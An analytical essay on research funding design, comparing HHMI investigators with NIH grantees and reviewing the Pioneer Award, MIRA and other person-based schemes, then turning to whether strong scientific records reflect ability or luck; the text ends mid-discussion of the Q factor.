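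## What does the comparison of HHMI investigators with NIH grantees show?

HHMI doesn't assign its awards at random, so measuring the effect of its support requires a comparison with similar scientists who went without it. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared HHMI investigators with accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants, and found that the HHMI group produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate. They first circulated the study as a working paper (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), and in its revised version they estimate that HHMI's support nearly doubled the number of papers a scientist published in the most cited 1% of the life sciences. The comparison also tested Manso's model of exploration, which predicts that terms like HHMI's should push people towards new work.

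### What the two funders offered in the 1990s

An R01 typically lasted three to five years, and in 2007 it paid an average of $225,000 a year in direct costs. NIH's panels took at least three months to review an application and often wanted a lot of preliminary evidence, so many scientists had to apply several times. Between renewals, grantees received little feedback and had limited room to change course, and their funding ended if NIH turned down a renewal.

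HHMI asked universities to nominate candidates and limited each to a few. Those it appointed stayed at their universities, where they typically led groups of 10 to 25 people. The first term lasted three years for an assistant professor, five for an associate professor and seven for a full professor. About 70% of the scientists in the study had five-year terms.

At the end of a term, an investigator submitted five papers and a short plan, then defended them in person before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI. These investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, so they could omit most of their work from the submission. The review took six weeks. Investigators who failed it kept their funding for two more years while they looked for other support. Investigators also met every year to present and criticise one another's work.

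HHMI investigators had a 15.5% chance of losing their appointments at the first review and, if they passed, a 28.3% chance at the second. On these figures, about two in five had lost their appointments by the end of the second review. The number of papers an investigator had published, or the number in the top 1%, made no detectable difference to the outcome of the first review. At the second, each extra paper in the top 1% was associated with a chance of renewal about five percentage points higher, roughly twice the increase for an extra paper of any kind. These estimates are rough because there were only 71 investigators, but they fit investigators' comments to the economists that the first review was lenient.

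### Building a comparison group

The HHMI group consisted of 73 scientists appointed in 1993, 1994 or 1995, excluding three who resigned voluntarily. Azoulay and colleagues had no information about the nominees HHMI turned down. They also could not compare appointees with nominees who narrowly missed out, because HHMI's reviewers gave letter grades instead of continuous scores.

The economists turned instead to 393 winners of five early-career prizes (the Pew, Searle, Beckman, Packard and Rita Allen scholarships). Together these go to about 60 life scientists a year who have just started their own laboratories. The prizes are small, with a Pew scholarship paying $60,000 a year for four years, so the winners needed other grants, especially from NIH, to carry on. The economists followed both groups until 2006.

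The two groups had finished their degrees at about the same time and worked on about equally novel topics, but the HHMI scientists had stronger records even before their appointment. By then they had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. By 2006 the averages were 21.0 and 7.9.

Before the award, the HHMI scientists had 2.3 times as many top papers as the prize winners, and afterwards they published 3.0 times as many (12.5 against 4.2). Much of the raw gap existed before HHMI funded them. If they had only kept their earlier 2.3-fold lead, they would have published about 9.6 top papers after appointment. The remaining difference of roughly three papers each could be due to the award or to something else.

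To make the groups more alike, the economists estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from factors including papers published as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, gender, degree and type of laboratory. Four HHMI investigators had done so well that no prize winner resembled them. Forty-five prize winners had almost no chance of appointment, mostly because they hadn't produced an influential paper since setting up their laboratories. The economists dropped these people, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

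The economists then gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like HHMI investigators. Each winner's weight was proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the winner's estimated chance of appointment. Someone with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as someone with a 10% chance.

In their preferred method, semiparametric difference-in-differences, they applied these weights to changes in output instead of levels:

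effect of the award = average change among HHMI investigators − weighted average change among prize winners

As in any difference-in-differences comparison, fixed advantages such as unusual curiosity drop out.

### More successes, and more disappointments

The table gives the extra output of HHMI investigators, converted into percentages from the coefficients that Azoulay and colleagues report.

| | No adjustment for selection | Weighted by chance of appointment | Plain difference-in-differences | Semiparametric difference-in-differences |
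|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 67% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 5% | 108% | 67% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 162% | 126% | 44% | 97% |

HHMI's advantage is largest for the most cited papers, whichever method one uses. The size of that advantage is much less certain. The standard error on the 97% estimate implies a 95% interval from about 23% to 215%, or from a modest improvement to a tripling.

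The second column gives the award's estimated effect on the scientists HHMI chose. The same method, with different weights, gives the effect it would have had on an average scientist from the two groups combined. For papers in the top 1%, the estimated effect is 126% for HHMI's choices and 94% for the average scientist. Advocates who think freedom helps people with taste most would expect a larger effect for HHMI's choices, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

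For three years after appointment, the HHMI scientists published no more than the weighted prize winners, and they pulled ahead only after four or five years. This delay fits Manso's model. When the economists asked eight current and former investigators about it, some said they had waited until their first renewal to branch out, while others had wanted to start on a new disease or laboratory animal at once.

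If HHMI's scientists were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. To check this, the economists counted a later paper as a hit if it ranked above all the scientist's earlier papers by citations, and as a flop if it ranked below all of them. Iva Greenwald of Columbia University, whom HHMI appointed in 1994, had three hits and three flops. Her flops ranked at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles, which would be respectable for most scientists, but her lowest-ranked earlier paper had reached the 52nd.

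The economists' summary says that HHMI investigators had 35% more flops, although the detailed estimates are 31% and 37%, depending on the weights. They think this is hard to reconcile with the idea that HHMI merely picks brilliant people and takes credit for their work.

The evidence of failure is weaker than it sounds, though, because people who publish more papers have more chances to publish a poor one. With the same weights, HHMI investigators published about 25% more papers overall, so flops rose only slightly faster than output. The raw averages were almost identical, at 3.48 flops per HHMI investigator and 3.45 per prize winner, and the excess appears only after adjusting for the scientists' earlier papers and other characteristics. HHMI investigators also published more papers in the bottom quarter by citations, but that estimate is so imprecise that we can't conclude much from it.

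The keywords that the US National Library of Medicine attaches to papers provide more direct evidence of exploration. The economists measured what share of a scientist's later keywords had already appeared on earlier papers, and estimated that this overlap was about 10% lower for HHMI investigators. In the raw data, it was 8.5% for HHMI investigators and 10.4% for prize winners, so both groups mostly used new keywords and differed by about two percentage points.

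HHMI investigators also used slightly newer keywords, and a wider range of journals cited their work. The difference in keyword age was about 2.7%, or only around seven months on an average of 23 years. José Luis Ricón, who writes Nintil, dismisses it as 0.027 years, but that estimate comes from a model of proportional differences.

Between 2003 and 2008, HHMI investigators applied for fewer R01 grants than the prize winners did (3.2 against 5.1 on average), and NIH reviewers gave their applications worse scores. The economists think the worse scores may reflect the panels' dislike of exploratory work. They also offer another explanation, that people with HHMI money put less effort into their NIH proposals.

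### Did HHMI's support cause the difference?

On his blog Nintil, Ricón counted more than 400 citations of the study but found no attempt to identify flaws in it. No one appears to have reanalyzed the data since. Ricón's review is the most detailed critique. He accepts that the HHMI scientists did better, but doubts that the award was the reason.

Ricón's main objection is that the economists lacked information HHMI had about the candidates. Their model of who gets appointed has a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means a candidate's record doesn't help predict appointment and values near 1 mean it predicts appointment almost perfectly. Papers in the top 1% mattered most, each raising the chance of appointment by three or four percentage points. HHMI was also about 12 percentage points more likely to appoint a woman than a man with a similar record. NIH funding made no detectable difference, even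 though HHMI's administrators had told the economists they valued it. Ricón bets that the part the model doesn't explain isn't random, because HHMI also interviews candidates.

A low score is not a flaw in itself, because if records predicted appointments perfectly, there would be no unappointed scientists with similar records to compare. Whether the comparison is fair depends on why scientists with equally good records were not appointed. It is fair if their universities had no nomination slot left that year, but not if HHMI's jury had noticed that they were less able.

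Ricón compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their past returns. Suppose two scientists have each published five top papers, but one of them owed two of those to luck. HHMI's jury recognises this and appoints the other scientist. Even without the award, the appointed scientist might have gone on to publish five more top papers, and the other three. In the weighted comparison, those two extra papers would wrongly count as an effect of HHMI's funding.

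Azoulay and colleagues reply that they based their model on interviews with senior HHMI administrators, and that the two groups were well matched on the novelty of their topics before the award. They also argue that HHMI's jury was unlikely to be better than the prize juries at spotting scientists who were about to branch out, since both juries were made up of the same kind of people. This last argument is not very convincing because, as they themselves point out, the prize juries judged people at the very start of their independent careers, when it was hard to separate their work from their mentors'. HHMI's jury typically saw them several years later, when there was much more evidence to judge them by.

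The timing of the results is a better defence. If the prize winners had merely been lucky, their luck should have run out soon after the comparison began, but they kept pace with the HHMI scientists for three years. This counts against the simplest version of Ricón's story. The economists admit, however, that they can't rule out that the jury recognised scientists with a promising idea that would take five years to produce results. The first papers after an appointment also tend to report work that began before it.

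The estimate also depends on the method. For papers in the top 1%, plain difference-in-differences gives 44% (Ricón rounds it to 43%), less than half the headline estimate. The economists argue that this lower figure is more vulnerable to earlier trends than their preferred estimate, though Ricón suggests they believe the reverse. HHMI's scientists had been unusually productive just before their appointment and would probably have slowed down afterwards anyway, so a plain before-and-after comparison understates the award's effect. Comparing them with prize winners who had also done exceptionally well should correct for this.

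That argument is sound if luck played an equal part in both groups' good runs. If HHMI had picked out the scientists whose runs would last, the correction would be too large. The plain estimate also uses every year, while the preferred one compares 1986–1994 with 1998–2006 and so leaves out most of the early period in which HHMI's scientists had no lead. This difference may explain part of the gap between 44% and 97%. The lower figure is still substantial, though its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 92%.

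The results also depended on the comparison group. In 2009 the economists also compared HHMI investigators with 92 scientists who had NIH's MERIT awards for highly promising projects. According to MIT News, HHMI investigators published twice as many papers in the top 5% as the prize winners, but about the same number as the MERIT group. In the top 1%, HHMI investigators published three times as many as the prize winners and 50% more than the MERIT group. The revised paper reports only the comparison with the prize winners. The gap with the MERIT group may have been smaller because those scientists were more able to begin with, or because their awards helped them in the same way as HHMI's funding. Ricón lists MERIT among the NIH schemes that resemble HHMI's.

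Adventurous scientists may also have sought out HHMI. The economists thought this unlikely because scientists couldn't apply and universities had few nominations to give. Ricón answers that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated creative people anyway.

### Money, students and freedom

Even if HHMI's support caused the whole improvement, it might have done so mostly through extra money rather than freedom. HHMI investigators received an average of $4.3 million from NIH over their careers, compared with $5.2 million for the prize winners, but they also had generous research budgets from HHMI. Azoulay and colleagues concede that HHMI investigators published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers.

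They suggest that this may be the wrong measure. If truly creative ideas are scarce, spending more on the people who have them will produce fewer extra papers per dollar, however well the money is spent. They cite a study that found R01 money had little effect on citations, which would make HHMI's larger budgets an unlikely explanation. But that study looked at applicants near NIH's funding cutoff, and they warn against applying it to scientists as successful as these. The keyword results don't have the same problem, since a larger budget doesn't obviously lead someone to change topics, but those effects were smaller.

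Students and postdoctoral researchers may also account for some of the gain. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners in the comparison group trained 90. The economists think talented young scientists with a taste for exploration probably chose to join HHMI laboratories. If so, some of the extra breakthroughs might have happened anyway in other laboratories.

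The economists give less weight to prestige as an explanation, because a separate study found that an HHMI appointment had only a very modest effect on citations to a scientist's earlier papers. Collaboration probably made the measured difference between the groups smaller, since 59 of the 73 investigators had written papers with at least one of the prize winners, who may have benefited from the connection.

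The researchers conclude that HHMI's incentives are the most likely explanation for the difference, but they acknowledge that this takes an interpretive leap. HHMI investigators received long terms, lenient first reviews, expert criticism, freedom to change projects and the money all together, so the study can't show which of these a funder could leave out.

### Both groups had already won as individuals

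The HHMI investigators and the prize winners in the comparison group were all selected as individuals, so the study doesn't test whether funders should choose people instead of projects. Azoulay and colleagues describe the two selection processes as very similar. In both, a jury of senior scientists looked for an impressive record and exceptional promise, and wasn't asked to judge a particular project. Yet people often treat the study as proof that funders should choose people. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding*, for example, mentions it while discussing agencies that ask reviewers to judge applicants' past performance and ignore their proposals.

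One group then had HHMI's support, while the other had to win grants for specific projects. The study therefore compares the terms on which talented scientists work after a jury has picked them out. It doesn't compare HHMI's choices with those a panel of project reviewers would have made.

The paper's theory has the same focus. In an appendix, the economists model how a single researcher works under project funding and person-based funding. She has to stay with her chosen project for two periods under project funding, but may drop it after the first under person-based funding. Her ability is the same in both cases, and only her freedom to switch changes.

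Like Manso's model, then, the results could support more generous terms for project grants. The study doesn't show whether such terms would work as well for grantees picked by a project panel, because everyone in it had already impressed a jury looking for exceptional people.

When the working paper came out, HHMI's spokeswoman told MIT News that the institute had identified highly creative scientists and given them freedom. The study provides evidence mainly about the freedom.

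The economists didn't recommend that NIH copy HHMI, and Azoulay didn't consider the study the last word on the topic. They doubted that the results would hold for less exceptional scientists, and thought the quality of the feedback might fall if a much larger programme had to find enough eminent reviewers. NIH also has to spread its money across many institutions, and project grants may be easier to defend to Congress because they seem less personal.

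### How the terms have changed

The scientists in the study joined HHMI more than thirty years ago, and both funders have changed their terms since. The study's description of R01s was based on grants that began between 1970 and 2002. Nintil points out that fewer than 10% of R01s now run for three years or less. If HHMI had kept its terms the same, the difference in funding length that the study relied on would now be much smaller.

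HHMI lengthened its investigators' terms from five years to seven. Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* reported that a new cohort of 19 investigators would be the first to receive the longer terms, worth roughly $8 million each. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) quotes HHMI's explanation that stable support lets researchers "take more risk and achieve more transformative advances". The study comparing HHMI investigators with NIH grantees can't be used to test whether the extra two years have that effect, because only about 15% of its HHMI scientists had seven-year first terms, and they were all full professors.

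HHMI has also stopped relying on universities to nominate candidates. When it sought about 20 new investigators in 2019, scientists at more than 200 institutions could apply directly, according to eCALS's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Investigator Program competition now open* (2019). The economists' argument that explorers couldn't nominate themselves would therefore not apply to recent cohorts, and a repeat of the study would have to account for self-selection.

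According to HHMI, applicants now need at least seven years in an independent faculty post, with no upper limit on career stage. In the 1990s the typical new investigator was about to come up for tenure. HHMI now has a longer record to judge, so its present scheme provides even less guidance to a funder who wants to back people near the start of their careers.

HHMI's review still centres on a few papers. DORA's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI)* describes a selection and renewal process in which scientists choose their five most significant articles from the previous five to seven years. Investigators can renew indefinitely if they keep passing the review.

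Failing a review is now easier on HHMI investigators than it used to be. Under HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* policy, last reviewed in October 2025, an investigator who fails keeps a full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget for two years. Someone who leaves early can ask HHMI to give their university up to $1.5 million to continue the research. Investigators who have passed at least two reviews can skip the next one and ask to leave over five years with full support.

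NIH's terms are less settled. The opinion piece *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (The Scientist, 2026) describes the termination of many existing awards early in the Trump administration, and slower and fewer new awards. NIH has also dropped the funding cutoffs that many of its institutes used, and is moving most new awards to multi-year funding. A scientist with a five-year R01 may now worry about losing it for reasons unrelated to her results, a risk that neither Manso's model nor the 2011 comparison accounts for.

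## What have other person-based schemes found?

NIH has borrowed parts of HHMI's approach for two awards. The Director's Pioneer Award gives a few scientists large grants to try something new, and the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) gives ordinary grantees of one NIH institute more freedom. Analysts have compared both with R01s but, as in the HHMI study, have had trouble separating the effect of freedom from the effects of money and selection.

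### The Pioneer Award

NIH started the Pioneer Award in 2004 because of concerns that its usual grants were too conservative to support visionary research. Scientists at any career stage could apply with a five-page essay and three letters of reference, and they didn't have to submit preliminary data or a budget. A panel interviewed the finalists. Winners received $500,000 a year for five years and had to devote at least 51% of their effort to the work.

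Pioneer Award reviewers gave more weight to an applicant's past performance than R01 reviewers usually do, but they also judged the proposed research, which had to depart substantially from anything the applicant or anyone else had done before. Pioneers therefore have to explore with no second term to look forward to, whereas HHMI investigators can continue an old line of work that is still going well and can hope for another term. This is an odd contract under Manso's model, in which most of the reward for exploring should come from later success.

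NIH commissioned the Science and Technology Policy Institute, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, to evaluate the 35 awards it made from 2004 to 2006. Anderson (2013), in *Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program-DP1*, described the four comparisons:

- 35 R01s in similar areas of science, held by people with similar backgrounds and at similar institutions and career stages
- 30 random sets of R01s, each costing about as much as all the Pioneer awards together ($87.5 million)
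- 39 HHMI investigators from the 2005 competition
- Pioneer finalists who didn't win

The evaluators analysed more than 20,000 publications. They also asked 94 experts to rate the impact and innovativeness of each scientist's best papers, up to five per person, after removing the funding source from the acknowledgements. The table compares the Pioneers with two of the groups.

| | Pioneers compared with matched R01s | Pioneers compared with HHMI investigators |
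|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | More per grant | Fewer per scientist |
| Papers per dollar | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Journal ranking | Higher | Lower |
| Experts' rating of impact | Higher | No clear difference |
| Experts' rating of innovativeness | Higher | No clear difference |

The matched R01s cost about half as much as the Pioneer awards, which probably explains why each produced fewer papers. Pioneers also had to spend most of their effort on the award, whereas R01 holders may divide their time among several grants. When the evaluators counted everything the scientists published after their awards, not only the papers credited to the grant, the Pioneers and the matched R01 holders didn't clearly differ.

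Papers credited to a grant are a poor measure of what the grant caused, since scientists who are denied one grant often get another. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared NIH applicants on either side of the funding cutoff. They estimated that a grant of about $1.7 million led to about one extra publication over the next five years, a 7% increase, though any R01 holder could credit far more than one paper to a grant of that size.

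The best evidence for the Pioneer Award is that experts rated the Pioneers above the matched R01 holders on both impact and innovativeness. But choosing each scientist's best five papers favours those with more papers to choose from. Suppose two grants produce papers of the same average quality, but one produces 20 papers and the other 10. The best five of the 20 would rank, on average, at about the 86th percentile, and the best five of the 10 at about the 73rd. The larger grant would look better at producing outstanding work even if both did equally well per dollar.

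The ratings could still reflect a real difference. Experts called an approach extremely innovative if, for example, it went against prevailing wisdom or relied on unproven techniques, and the Pioneer Award asked for that kind of research. Requiring scientists to move beyond familiar research probably had some effect on how unusual their work was. But we can't tell from the ratings how much of the gap came from the requirement and how much from the extra money.

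HHMI investigators published more papers than the Pioneers and received more citations in total. They also had more money, about $960,000 a year from HHMI compared with about $600,000 from the Pioneer Award, and the differences in papers and citations disappeared per dollar of funding. Experts rated the two groups similarly. But the groups had only 35 and 39 people, so the evaluation could easily have missed a moderate difference.

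The random sets of R01s show what else $87.5 million could have funded. Each set contained 64 to 100 grants, so the alternative to 35 Pioneers was roughly 85 ordinary projects. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the award's terms, because the R01 holders worked in different fields from the Pioneers and had different records.

The unsuccessful finalists are the comparison group that deals best with selection. But the summary of expert ratings, which gives the most favourable result, compares the Pioneers only with the matched R01 holders and the HHMI investigators.

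Anderson thought that higher funding appeared to lead to higher impact, and that the gap between Pioneers and matched R01 holders might be due to the money or to features of the programme such as its flexibility. A more enthusiastic public summary from NIH described Pioneer research as "more pioneering" than R01 research, and as similar to that of HHMI investigators once the evaluators tried to account for total support. The ratings support that description, but they don't show that the same scientists would have done less pioneering work with R01s of the same size.

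### MIRA and the value of a secure renewal

The Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) is meant for most of the scientists an institute supports, whereas the Pioneer Award is for a small elite. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which funds basic biomedical research, made the first MIRAs in 2016. Each one pays for all of a laboratory's work within the institute's mission for up to five years. According to NIH's current funding notice, *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA)*, holders can follow new directions within that mission without being tied to aims they proposed in advance.

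In return she gives up most other NIGMS research grants. Scientists who had been receiving more than $400,000 a year from the institute also generally take a cut of about 12%. In a comment collected by Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes to science funding, Duke University biologist Daniel Lew said that the longer term and having fewer grants to write made up for the cut. The group also reports that at institutions that pay high salaries, the investigator's own pay can use up much of the grant.

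MIRA holders have been much more likely than R01 holders to keep their funding. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) reported these rates for the first year in which MIRAs came up for renewal:

| Renewal rate, fiscal year 2021 | R01 | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 45% | 86% |
| Established investigators | 48% | 94% |
| Scientists renewing a first grant they won early in their careers | 33% | 72% |

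Suppose an established scientist has two R01s of $200,000 a year each. If each has a 48% chance of renewal and the outcomes are independent, she has a 23% chance of keeping both and a 27% chance of losing both. Her expected funding in the next term is $192,000 a year. If she exchanges them for a MIRA with a 12% cut, she gets $352,000 a year with a 6% chance of losing it at renewal, so her expected funding in the next term is about $331,000 a year.

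This exaggerates the benefit, because people who win two R01s probably have a better than average chance of renewing them. Still, NIGMS (2024) found that among scientists who had at least two of its R01s in 2014 and never moved to a MIRA, only 40% still had two or more by the second year of follow-up.

The high renewal rate doesn't show that MIRA holders did better research. NIGMS had said beforehand, in the American Society for Cell Biology's *MIRA at three years*, that it intended to keep the success rate for MIRA renewals above the rate for R01 renewals. The established investigators who renewed in 2021 were also an unusual group, because the first two rounds had been open only to people with two NIGMS R01s or one very large one.

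The renewal rate is better understood as one of the terms of the award. It gives scientists some of the protection from early failure that is optimal in Manso's model, but MIRA has no soft landing like HHMI's. If a renewal fails, the grant ends with its term. The scientist can't revise and resubmit the renewal and has to apply for a new award. A scientist who used to have two grants can therefore lose all her NIGMS funding in one decision, though that decision is now much less likely to go against her.

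### Do MIRA holders do better work?

In May 2022 the institute's director, Jon Lorsch, presented a comparison of MIRA and R01 investigators to its advisory council. *NIGMS Director Highlights MIRA Program at Advisory Council* (Robinson-Hamm, 2022) reported that established MIRA holders published significantly more papers a year than matched R01 holders. Early-career scientists from the first MIRA cohorts did too, but those from more recent cohorts published at the same rate as their R01 counterparts. Good Science Project quotes the overall result as "slightly higher productivity and citations".

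Robinson-Hamm notes that the recent cohorts had less time to publish. Selection could also explain the pattern. NIGMS funded 29% of early-career MIRA applicants in the scheme's first two years and 42% from 2019 onwards. If reviewers can recognise stronger applicants at all, the earlier winners should have been stronger on average, and would have published more whatever the terms of their grants.

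Early-career MIRA holders also had more money. Nearly all received $250,000 a year, while the median for comparable R01s was $210,000. MIRAs usually last five years and NIGMS R01s about four, so the whole award came to around $1.25 million instead of $840,000, or about 50% more. If the goal is publications, a slight increase in the number per year is a small return on the extra money.

The result for established investigators may be more convincing, depending on how the institute chose the comparison group. NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes* describes a separate study of grant applications, in which the institute matched MIRA and R01 holders on race or ethnicity, gender, years since their first R01 and average NIGMS funding. If it matched them the same way to compare publications, money would explain less of the difference. But those criteria don't include the scientists' earlier publications, and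 the MIRA holders had chosen to apply and then impressed a review panel. R01 holders with new ideas have more reason to give up a grant with fixed aims for a MIRA.

MIRA may also save time. Robinson-Hamm reports that MIRA holders applied for fewer grants from other NIH institutes than matched R01 holders did, although some scientists had expected them to apply for more. In 2021, 42% of early-career applicants' MIRA applications succeeded, compared with 17% of their R01 applications. That is about 2.4 applications for each MIRA and six for each R01. The gap is partly because the institute chose to put its money into MIRAs, and the odds would worsen if many more people applied.

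Good Science Project argues that publications and citations averaged over a few years would probably miss the most important benefit, which is more unconventional discoveries over perhaps 20 years. That may be true, but the same argument could also be used to dismiss almost any disappointing result in the meantime. The group makes a better practical suggestion, which is for NIH to invite a random selection of investigators to apply for awards like MIRA, then compare them with investigators who weren't invited.

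NIGMS has lost much of its chance to run a trial. By 2025, more than 70% of its scientists with R01s or equivalent grants held MIRAs, as did more than 95% of new early-career awardees, according to *Highlights from NIGMS Strategic Plan Outcomes Presentation* (Randolph, 2026). The few early-career scientists who still win ordinary R01s from NIGMS may be too unusual to make a good comparison group. A trial would be easier elsewhere in NIH, where awards like MIRAs are still rare. NIGMS plans to publish a longer report on its strategic plan later in 2026.

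### More time for an ordinary project

Funders can also give scientists more time without changing the selection process. The US National Cancer Institute has offered some early-career grantees two years of support beyond the usual five-year R01. *From improvised to intentional*, an article on the careers of physician-scientists, credits this with a nearly 40% increase in success at winning a second R01. About 35% of the scientists had a second R01 by year four.

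This is modest evidence in favour of longer terms, though winning a second grant doesn't show that a scientist has discovered anything. Scientists with extra years of funding have more time to collect the preliminary data that reviewers want, so they might win more grants without doing more original work. The result would also overstate the benefit if the institute gave the extra years to people who were already stronger.

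Wellcome made a more radical change in 2009, when it decided to replace project grants with investigator awards. It wanted to give good researchers longer and more flexible support, so that they could take on larger questions and spend less time applying for money. In 2021 it replaced the investigator awards with Discovery Awards, which can last up to eight years and are open to teams as well as individuals.

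These changes are hard to evaluate because Wellcome made them for everyone at once, leaving no similar group of its own applicants on the old terms. A comparison of research before and after 2009 would also reflect changes in science, in other funders' budgets and in who applied to Wellcome. Wellcome could have learned much more by keeping a random half of its successful applicants on project grants for a few years.

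### Money that comes with the job

Some scientists have flexible funding without winning an award. Universities in Japan have traditionally given their researchers block funding, which they can use without submitting a proposal to an outside panel. *Funding Model and Creativity in Science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) used a survey of researchers in Japan to compare papers that relied on block funding with those that relied on competitive project grants.

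On average, papers from competitive grants were more novel than papers from block funding, but this was true only for high-status researchers, such as senior and male researchers. For junior and female researchers, competitive grants were associated with less novelty. This may be because panels trust an eminent professor with an unusual idea but want a safer plan from someone they don't know.

If that is right, elite person-based awards tend to give freedom to the people who need it least. Senior scientists with famous records can already get unconventional projects past a panel, while junior scientists have to build a reputation first. The study doesn't prove this, because researchers weren't randomly assigned to a type of funding and may have used different sources for different kinds of work. But it suggests that funders should test flexible awards on junior researchers before assuming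 that results from HHMI's eminent investigators apply to them.

NIH employs some scientists in its own laboratories, where they don't have to win project grants to keep working. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* compared 1,594 of these internal projects with 97,054 grants to outside institutions between 2009 and 2019. Together, they were linked to more than 621,000 publications. The outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, but the internal projects produced more work per dollar that influenced later clinical studies.

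The study attributes this contrast to the incentives in each system. University scientists need papers and citations to win their next grant, whereas NIH can reward its own staff for work that serves its health mission. This fits the earlier argument that researchers with freedom may pursue aims their funder doesn't share, and it suggests that employing researchers is one way to bring their aims closer to the funder's. But the two groups also study different topics, some of which lead to clinical work much sooner than others, and the internal scientists have access to NIH's own research hospital. The cause of the gap is therefore uncertain, although the sample of nearly 100,000 projects allows a precise estimate of its size.

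### What would researchers give up for more time?

In a survey for *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked academics in the United States how hypothetical grants would change their research strategy, randomly varying each grant's size and length. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. All the effects were small.

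The result for tenured professors makes sense if a long grant alone doesn't make failure safe. An assistant professor with seven years of funding may still lose her job after five if she has no results by then. A funder that wants her to explore would also have to persuade her university to tolerate failure. HHMI's investigators in the 1990s were typically about to come up for tenure, and an HHMI appointment probably helped their chances, so their grants may have worked partly by making their jobs safer.

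Myers and Tham also asked researchers to choose between larger and longer grants, and found them very unwilling to give up money for time. So if a funder spreads the same sum over more years, many applicants will consider it a worse grant. Lew was enthusiastic about MIRA despite the 12% cut, but that doesn't really contradict this finding, because MIRA also gave him more freedom and fewer applications to write.

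They concluded that the design of a grant probably affects who applies more than how the winners behave. Imaginary grants are weak evidence about behaviour, since people may not know how they would respond to seven secure years until they have them. But the randomisation deals with a problem in all the real schemes, because the researchers who considered long grants were no more talented or adventurous than those who considered short ones.

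Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) make a stronger case for choosing people carefully. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, they used researchers' willingness to pay for things like money and time to infer how productive they believe themselves to be. A small number of researchers had estimates far above the rest. The economists calculated that dividing existing research budgets more efficiently could be worth billions of dollars, and that better ways of identifying talented scientists would bring large gains.

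Those gains depend on researchers judging their own ability accurately. A scientist with poor taste and great confidence would also be willing to pay a lot for another year of funding. Even if researchers do judge themselves accurately, a funder can't rely on asking applicants how good they are, because applicants would have reason to exaggerate if money depended on the answer.

### What the schemes show together

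Flexible awards seem to produce at least as much conventional output as project grants that cost the same. The Pioneers matched R01 holders on papers per dollar and HHMI investigators on both papers and citations per dollar. MIRA holders did at least as well as their R01 counterparts. These results give little support to critics who expect scientists to waste unrestricted money. NIH's internal laboratories are the main exception, although their work had more influence on clinical research.

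There is less evidence for the claim that freedom produces more breakthroughs. It comes mostly from the HHMI study and from expert ratings of the Pioneers' best papers, and in both cases the scientists with more freedom also had larger awards. MIRA could have provided a better test because it funds scientists well below the level of HHMI's stars, but the published results cover publication and citation rates, not exceptional discoveries.

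None of the schemes shows that funders can recognise research taste. NIH could test this among the Pioneer finalists who went on to work with ordinary grants, by checking whether the interviewers' opinions predicted more about their later work than the finalists' records did. Until someone runs that test, funders have better reason to copy the flexible terms of these awards than to trust their ability to pick winners.

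## Does a strong record show lasting ability or luck?

Funders who back people assume that researchers who chose well before will choose well again. Whether they are right depends on how much of a good record came from luck, and on whether the rest came from the researcher's judgement.

Research on scientific careers supports a position between two extremes that Nintil describes. In the first, all scientists are equally talented and the successful ones were lucky, so HHMI's terms should work for anyone and a funder gains nothing by choosing carefully. In the second, talent is very unequal, so choosing carefully matters a great deal and extending the same terms to everyone would bring smaller gains.

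### Why the best records flatter their owners

Suppose researchers' performance in one decade has a correlation of 0.5 with their performance in the next. We should then expect someone who was two standard deviations above average in the first decade to be one above average in the second:

expected later position = correlation × early position = 0.5 × 2 = 1

A record reflects both ability and luck, so a funder who picks the best records tends to pick people who had plenty of both. These people keep their ability but can't expect the same luck again, so their later records tend to be weaker even if they work just as hard. This effect is called regression toward the mean. If ability stays constant and luck in one decade is unrelated to luck in the next, the correlation between records in the two decades equals the share of the variation in records that comes from ability.

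A record can overstate a researcher's ability and still help predict later performance. If performance follows a bell curve, about one in eight of these researchers would again be at least two standard deviations above average, compared with about one in 44 researchers in general. But another one in eight would fall below average.

### The Q factor

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years, and found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence, from first to last. Frank Wilczek won the 2004 Nobel Prize in physics for the first paper he published. John Fenn won the 2002 chemistry prize for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

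Physicists tend to produce their most cited paper in their first 20 years, but changes in how much they publish account for this. The timing looked the same when the citations were shuffled among each physicist's papers. Papers published after the biggest hit received no more citations, on average, than those published before it. A funder who waits for a breakthrough and then backs its author may be paying for ordinary work.

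These results might suggest that every paper is a ticket in the same lottery, and that the most successful scientists simply bought more tickets. The researchers tested this and rejected it, because physicists with an outstanding best paper usually had a consistent record of well-cited papers too. They proposed instead that each scientist has a constant personal factor, Q, which multiplies the potential of each project:

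citations = Q × p

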